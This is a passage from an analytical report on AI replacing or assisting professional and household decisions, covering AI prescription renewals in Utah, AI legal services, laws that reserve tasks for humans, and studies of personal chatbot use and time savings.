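Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026, but the service was still running at the start of December. Other states may follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI, and that lawmakers in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere have proposed to license AI medical services outright. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by a Palantir co-founder.

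### Chatbots instead of professionals

Clients don't need a regulator's permission to ask a chatbot. In a 2025 survey by Ryan McBain and colleagues, about 13 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used AI chatbots for mental health advice, which implies more than five million young people. The large number of AI-written claims in German social courts shows that people also use AI in place of lawyers. Many of those claimants would once have needed a lawyer to write such a text, or would not have sued.

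Rules on unauthorised practice are hard to apply to general chatbots. People may represent themselves in court and treat their own headaches, and the company behind a chatbot can say that it offers information and tells users to see a professional. Regulators have an easier case when a company claims its product can replace a professional. DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 to settle a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission. But that complaint was about deceptive advertising, and a company that makes no such claim for its chatbot avoids it.

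How much income professionals lose this way is unclear, because many of these users would never have paid for an appointment. Most people also seem to want a professional involved. Law360's *SRA OKs 1st AI Law Firm* cites a survey of more than 4,000 British and American consumers in which only 4 percent said they would trust AI alone with legal services. People with an urgent legal problem may act differently from how they answer a survey.

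### Competition between licence holders

Garfield charges £2 for a polite reminder to a debtor, £7.50 for a formal letter before legal action and £50 for the court claim. A solicitor who bills £200 an hour earns £7.50 in two and a quarter minutes, so a rival who wants this work has to use similar software. But many solicitors had probably stopped taking on small debts long ago, so Garfield may mostly be competing with creditors who write their own letters or don't pursue the debt.

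For larger cases, the pressure to use AI comes from what clients are billed. The American Bar Association advises that lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they spend, even if AI has cut a day's drafting to an hour. A client who knows this can ask why another firm's bill was lower. Each firm keeps its licence and its lawyers sign every document, but firms whose lawyers still draft without AI lose price-sensitive clients.

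Doctors may face something similar. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told the Associated Press that he wants AI to take over routine tasks, such as ordering tests and analysing results, so that each doctor can manage thousands more patients. If that works, a clinic whose doctors read every result themselves will have to charge more or pay those doctors less.

### Insurers, employers and juries

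Many professionals don't control how long they spend on a case. In 2023 ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used a system that compared diagnoses with treatments and picked out claims to refuse. Company doctors signed off on the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. The software was simple by today's standards, but the case shows how an employer can have licensed doctors sign off on decisions that software has in effect already made.

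Fear of being sued can also push professionals to follow AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment at Brown University in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56 percent sided with the patient. The share rose to 73 percent when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. It fell to 49 percent among people who learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

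The experiment used mock jurors rather than real ones, and it covered only cases in which the radiologist had missed something. Still, a radiologist who has heard of such results may decide that agreeing with the software is safer, and may order a second scan that she thinks unnecessary. In another experiment, about 75 percent of participants sided against a radiologist who looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53 percent when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Hospitals could protect themselves, and their doctors' independent judgment, by requiring radiologists to read scans both before and after the AI does. But the second reading uses up much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

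### Laws that reserve a human role

Some legislatures have reserved particular tasks for people. Four American laws show how differently they can draw the line.

| Law | What it reserves for people | Date | What AI may still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, therapy | Conducting therapy and approving treatment plans | In force since August 2025 | Scheduling, billing, record-keeping |
| California, health insurance | Refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity | In force since January 2025 | Sort requests and, on the usual reading, approve them |
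| California, community colleges | Being the instructor of record for a course | In force since January 2025 | Help with teaching and marking |
| New York, state employees | Existing posts and duties | Enacted December 2024, amended 2025 | Support staff who keep their jobs |

Illinois has the broadest ban on AI therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* aims to ensure that qualified professionals deliver therapy. It binds licensed therapists as well as technology companies, so it restricts delegation to AI in a way that licensing alone doesn't. Baker Botts' *Illinois Enacts First-in-the-Nation Guardrails on AI Therapy* explains that therapists may use AI for administration and support, such as organising referrals, but not for the therapeutic conversation. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 for each violation. The Act exempts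 religious counselling, peer support and self-help material.

Hooper Lundy (2026) reports that Maine has since reserved therapy for licensed professionals as well. Such laws are easiest to enforce against a company that advertises an AI therapist. They have less effect on a teenager who confides in a general chatbot, or on a therapist who pastes her notes into one at home.

California's insurance law addresses the problem at Cigna by requiring a qualified clinician to make any decision against the patient, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. Nobody can do that in 1.2 seconds, but the law sets no minimum time, so a regulator would need the insurer's logs to prove a breach. The law also doesn't reach employers who insure their own workers. Federal law governs those plans, which nationally cover most people with insurance through a job. Approvals don't need a clinician,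 which is sensible from the patient's point of view, since few patients will object to a machine approving their operation quickly.

The college law does much less. A qualified person must be the instructor of record, but one instructor could hold that title for many courses while AI does most of the teaching. New York's law protects jobs more than it protects human judgment. State employees may not lose their positions or hours because of the state's use of AI, and the law restricts the transfer of their duties to AI. It would hinder a government that wanted to save money the Dutch way. But the legislature can repeal the law, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

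Utah, having tested AI without a doctor, is now drafting the most careful definition of what a doctor's review must involve. A draft bill that the state posted on 24 November 2026, for its 2027 session, requires a licensed provider to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect, with power to change it. According to Nonalgorithmic, five things would not count:

- checking only a sample of outputs
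- checking after the output has reached the patient
- confirming merely that the system ran or that a form is complete
- letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it
- review by someone with too many outputs, too little time or too little information

The last item would cover both Cigna's batches and the contractor who gives reviewers 90 seconds a claim. The draft also bars hospitals from making use of an AI tool a condition of employment or payment, which would protect a doctor who refuses to use one. Systems that act without such review could operate only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's, and whoever controls them would be subject to malpractice claims, as health care providers are.

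The state calls the draft "not set in stone". Other governments are moving the opposite way. On 28 December, a federal rule will end the requirement that certified record systems disclose how their predictive tools work. Senator Bill Cassidy has proposed that Medicare test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. If Medicare, the largest payer in American medicine, covered such systems, hospitals would have a strong reason to lobby for weaker rules on review.

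### How boundaries moved before

States almost never abolish a licence, but they change what it covers. Nurse practitioners, nurses with advanced training who can diagnose and prescribe, are the best-studied example. The first programme to train them opened in Colorado in 1965. Sixty years later, more than half the states let them practise without a doctor's supervision, and the rest still impose some restriction.

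Politics explains part of this pace. A 2017 study by Benjamin McMichael found that states were more likely to keep the restrictions when doctors' groups spent more on politics, and more likely to relax them when hospitals spent more. Hospitals employ nurse practitioners and benefit from paying them less than doctors. AI companies and hospitals could form a similar but better-funded alliance, and a software company doesn't have to wait for people to be trained.

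Morris Kleiner and colleagues found in 2016 that letting nurse practitioners work independently lowered the price of a routine check-up for a child by 3 to 16 percent, with no sign of harm in infant deaths or malpractice premiums. Results in harder cases were less reassuring. David Chan and Yiqun Chen found that in emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed 11 percent longer and had 20 percent more preventable hospital admissions afterwards than patients treated by doctors. Clinicians varied more within each profession than between the two.

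Utah's experience partly fits this history. The state's memo cites pharmacists' emergency refills as a precedent for AI renewals, and Doctronic's application mentions earlier laws that let nurse practitioners and pharmacists prescribe. Each extension of a licence makes the next look like a smaller step. But a nurse practitioner is a licensed person who can lose her livelihood. By contrast, researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* identify five parties to an automated renewal, from the developer to the patient who clicked through the terms of service, with no clear line of responsibility between them.

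In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It proposed to remove these clauses for renewals. The researchers still reported a cap on damages at the end of August. The office now says that companies in its trials may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

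### Is the protection worth its price?

Mark Anderson and colleagues estimated that American laws from 1900 to 1940 requiring midwives to hold a licence cut maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. Licensing helps patients because they can't easily tell a good doctor from a confident one, and a bad choice may be impossible to undo. The same reasoning applies to AI, which can sound confident about anything. The American College of Physicians (2026) argued along these lines that doctors should keep overseeing Utah's renewals.

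Licences also make services scarcer. Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others don't, and estimated in 2023 that licensing an occupation reduces its value to workers and customers by about 12 percent. Customers thought the work was better, but not by quite enough to make up for the higher prices. The estimate doesn't cover doctors and lawyers, who need a licence in every state. Legal help is clearly scarce, though. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, found in 2022 that poor Americans got no help or too little with 92 percent of their serious civil legal problems.

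Critics add that professionals defend their own incomes in the name of safety. Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute says resistance to medical AI comes mainly from economic fears. Some of it surely does, but a safety argument that serves a profession's interests can still be correct. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical board, worried about patients on blood thinners who develop a stomach ulcer between visits, and the state itself then proposed stricter screening for those drugs.

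The shortage of professionals people can find and afford matters as much as licensing does in determining whether humans keep making the decisions. Regulators admitted Garfield because small businesses couldn't afford solicitors, and Utah admitted Doctronic partly because rural patients couldn't find doctors. Both had a good reason not to wait, since many clients would otherwise have had no professional at all. If a profession served more people at affordable prices, its regulator would have less reason to admit AI. As things stand, AI is likely to make decisions first for the clients whom professionals serve least, while wealthier clients keep paying for a human professional.

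## Households and unpaid work

A household that refuses to use AI can't go out of business. Rival households can't replace it, and no funder cuts its budget for doing housework badly. If households delegate to AI, they do so for reasons other than the threat of closure.

Delegating household work to AI could look like a loss in official statistics. The American household accounts leave out personal computers, Bridgman explains, because people also use them for leisure. If a chatbot halved the time a family spent on paperwork, the accounts would show only the drop in hours of unpaid work, and therefore less production.

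### Personal use of chatbots

By June 2026, 49 percent of American adults used chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier, according to Pew figures in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Much of this use has nothing to do with a job. Work-related requests fell from 51.6 percent of consumer ChatGPT use in July 2024 to 32.2 percent in September 2026, according to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), which draws on files that OpenAI released in October.

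OpenAI bases these figures on a million messages a month from adults. It uses a language model to classify whether each message, in the context of the conversation, is probably part of someone's work. OpenAI's published instructions include "rewrite this HR complaint" as an example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as an example of non-work. The model also assigns each message one of 23 labels, which OpenAI groups into seven topics. OpenAI then adds random noise to the totals to protect users' privacy.

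The sample covers only accounts that individuals manage, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). An office worker drops out of the sample if her employer buys her a business account, so the work share can fall even if nobody uses ChatGPT more at home. Most of the fall also seems to have happened by June 2025, when, as Rijo notes, an earlier OpenAI study already put non-work use above 70 percent.

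OpenAI's classifier has no separate category for school, so homework generally counts as non-work. Anthropic (2026) uses its model Claude to sort anonymised conversations into work, personal use and coursework. In a sample from one week in February 2026, personal use had risen from 35 to 42 percent since November, while coursework had fallen from 19 to 12 percent, so their combined share was still 54 percent (Anthropic, 2026). Part of the change occurred because some students were on holiday in February. In later data, personal use was about 35 percent on weekdays and just under 50 percent at weekends (Anthropic, 2026).

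At home, people still mostly use AI for information and advice rather than to carry out tasks. Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and fitness questions, is the largest topic on ChatGPT, at 28.1 percent of all requests. Personal conversations with Claude most often produce an explanation (25 percent) or a recommendation (22 percent), and only 6 percent produce a document. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people mostly ask ChatGPT for information outside work and are more than twice as likely to have it carry out a task at work.

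Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyses 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that American volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the most common of 28 main topics, at 10.2 percent of conversations. A broader count that included emotional support put health at 22 percent. Emotional support made up 4 percent of all conversations.

Estimates of how many people turn to chatbots for companionship or personal advice vary more. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of ChatGPT messages. But according to an internal OpenAI document leaked to the *New York Times*, about 15 percent of conversations sought life advice, nearly half of it about relationships and similar problems (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life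 Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). Relationships and similar problems would then account for about 7 percent of conversations. The categories differ, and a request for help replying to an angry sister could count as either advice or writing.

### Whether AI saves time at home

Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, tracked browsing on American home computers from 2021 to 2024. They used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to estimate how useful it would later be to them. A household that spent much of its time on sites ChatGPT can largely replace, such as Wikipedia, counted as highly exposed. Simply comparing ChatGPT users with other people would have been misleading, because someone who loses a job may take up ChatGPT and start looking for work in the same week.

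They then measured how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 in 42,886 households. Compared with similar households, those with 2.7 times the exposure (one unit on a logarithmic scale) were 1.9 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT, and their leisure browsing grew by about 2.9 percent more. If ChatGPT caused all of that extra leisure, its effect on a household that adopted it was

0.029 / 0.019 ≈ 1.5 on the logarithmic scale, or about 4.5 times as much leisure browsing.

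Time spent on productive sites, such as those for education, shopping and job searches, did not change measurably, even when time on ChatGPT is included. Blank and colleagues infer from a model of how people divide their time that ChatGPT made productive tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient. A task that took an hour would then take between 22 and 34 minutes.

These estimates are sensitive to small errors, because dividing by 0.019 multiplies any error by more than fifty. If exposed households had increased their leisure browsing by just 1 percent for an unrelated reason, that alone would account for a third of the effect. Blank and colleagues found no such difference in the year before ChatGPT's release, which makes this explanation less likely. But given their margins of error, leisure browsing could have risen by anything from 10 percent to eighteenfold, and productive time could have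 more than halved or more than doubled.

It is also unclear where the time came from. Total browsing rose, so the extra leisure can't all have come from time on productive sites. The rest may have come from phone browsing, which the data don't cover, or from offline activities. The study can't show whether AI reduced cooking, cleaning or childcare, which take up much more unpaid work time than online errands.

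Zhao and colleagues instead took AI away. They randomly assigned 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked their access to more than thirty such tools. The longer break had no measurable effect on time spent working. If AI had been saving these people much time, their work should have taken longer without it, unless they left some of it undone.

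Among the people who gave up AI for two weeks, in-person interactions rose by 0.18 standard deviations relative to the other group, and loneliness fell by 0.10, which is a small effect. The two studies are compatible if AI gives people more leisure but they spend it on screens.

### Convenience

The timing of requests suggests that convenience explains a lot of personal use. Anthropic found that people ask Claude for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average, and ask for sleep advice most often at around 5 a.m. Health questions to ChatGPT also peak at 5 or 6 a.m., when they make up about one in eight conversations in the Rutgers data. Few doctors are available then, and a person who can't sleep gets the same benefit from asking whether or not the neighbours use AI.

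### Contests between households

Households compete for some things. A popular school has limited places and a job usually goes to one applicant, so success depends on how a person compares with others. Economists call this a positional contest. The more people use AI in such a contest, the greater the disadvantage of refusing to use it.

Suppose 100 people are looking for work, and each can write ten applications a month by hand. Suppose also that employers offer 20 jobs a month and choose among the applications at random. Each person can then expect 10 × 20/1,000 = 0.2 offers a month, or one every five months. AI lets a person send 50 applications in the same time.

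| Who uses AI | Monthly offers for a user | Monthly offers for a non-user |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 0.20 |
| One person | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| Everyone but one | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Everyone | 0.20 | – |

The first job seeker to use AI for applications gains at the expense of the others. Once they all use it, their chances are the same as before, but employers have 5,000 applications to read instead of 1,000. The last person still refusing to use AI can expect an offer only once every 25 months.

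Real employers don't choose at random, and AI may help people find jobs that suit them, which would benefit employers too. But employers learn less from a well-written cover letter once anyone can produce one. They could respond by having AI sort the applications, or by limiting how many they accept and relying more on interviews.

A firm that refuses to use AI may close, whereas a job seeker who refuses may be out of work for much longer. That can be ruinous, but her household still exists and she can change her mind next month. The pressure is also limited to her job search and gives her no reason to use AI for other household decisions, such as what to eat. Customers usually benefit when firms compete to cut costs, but competition among job seekers creates no extra jobs.

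There is little evidence that people use AI because of competitive pressure. Blank and colleagues found that the job sites Indeed and LinkedIn took up an unusually large share of browsing around ChatGPT sessions, as did school platforms, by a wider margin. But adopting ChatGPT did not measurably change the share of browsing time that households spent on job searches. A student's browsing would also look the same whether she used AI because her classmates do or because the essay is dull. Telling students how many of their classmates use AI, as researchers told European firms about their competitors, would help separate the two motives.

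Dating is also partly a contest. Faisal describes a hedge-fund worker in Manhattan who had chatbots polish his dating profile and interpret messages from his dates. If his rivals do the same, an unpolished profile looks worse by comparison. However, a good match makes both people better off, so competing for dates is less like competing for a fixed prize than competing for a job is.

Wealthier households may have an advantage in such contests. By the end of 2024, 20 percent of high-income households in the browsing study had used ChatGPT, compared with 13 percent of low-income ones, and the gap had widened over the year. A household that is slow to adopt AI loses only convenience in tasks such as finding recipes, but it may fall behind earlier adopters when competing for school places.

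### Requirements from outside

Organisations can leave households little choice but to deal with AI, as when a bank closes its branches and handles complaints only through a chatbot. The bank has delegated its own work, not its customers', but it may also have given them new work, as Robodebt did when it made people enter old pay records online. A tired customer might hand the new work to an AI system of her own.

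People use AI to cope with demands from government. Requests to Claude about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. In the Rutgers data, 7.8 percent of conversations involved politics, government or law, and just over half of those were about the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. But the government doesn't require people to use AI for their tax returns, and many of them could presumably have asked an accountant or a relative instead. The figures don't measure how many had no alternative.

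### What counts as delegation at home

A cook who asks an AI for a recipe delegates very little, because she can ignore or change it. She delegates more if the AI plans the week's meals and orders the food without asking her.

The effect of using AI for homework depends on who delegates what. A father who has AI explain fractions to his daughter delegates some of his teaching. If she copies the answers from AI, she delegates the practice that the homework was meant to give her, and no one else can do her learning for her.

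Some care decisions, such as whether to take a feverish child to hospital, have much higher stakes. Mothers in the Rutgers panel asked about a child's health 2.6 times as often as fathers, so AI may be entering this work mainly through them. Users asked a question in four in five health conversations, and asked ChatGPT to write or produce something in only 6 percent. The parent still decides, and unlike an official with a file, she can look at the child. But her decision is mostly a formality if she always does what the chatbot recommends.

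The law lets only the voter cast her vote, but it can't stop her from asking AI whom to vote for. Users in the Rutgers panel asked ChatGPT for evidence in only 0.22 percent of political conversations and brought in an outside source in 0.36 percent, though they may have checked elsewhere without saying so. When they disputed an answer, they mostly asserted a view they already held. A slight bias in a popular model could push millions of votes in the same direction, far more than a badly informed relative could influence.

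### Control over one's own life

AI can give households more control by making them less dependent on experts and offices. A woman who can't afford a lawyer can find out in a minute what a letter from the benefits agency means and whether she can appeal. She then makes the decision herself, with more information. Even when the AI does the whole task, she may be glad to spend the evening on something she cares about more.

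Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence for the opposite view. Two weeks after the experiment ended, people who had given up AI for the longer period felt more competent and more autonomous than the others, both by 0.18 standard deviations. In their written answers, 7.7 percent mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. If a household stops asking friends for help, it may have fewer friends to ask when the AI is wrong or unavailable.

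The result on autonomy is weaker than it looks. It appeared only after the break, when people were free to use AI again, and they may simply have been proud of lasting two weeks. Only 442 of the 625 participants answered the follow-up survey, and there were more dropouts in the group that had stopped for one day. Feeling autonomous is also different from being in control, since someone can feel more capable while filing a worse tax return.

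Households can reverse their decisions more easily than most organisations. Participants in one study agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, although the study admitted only people willing to accept that amount. A family can start planning its own meals again tonight, while an agency that has dismissed its caseworkers would need years to rebuild its staff. But a teenager who has never written an essay without AI would first have to learn how.
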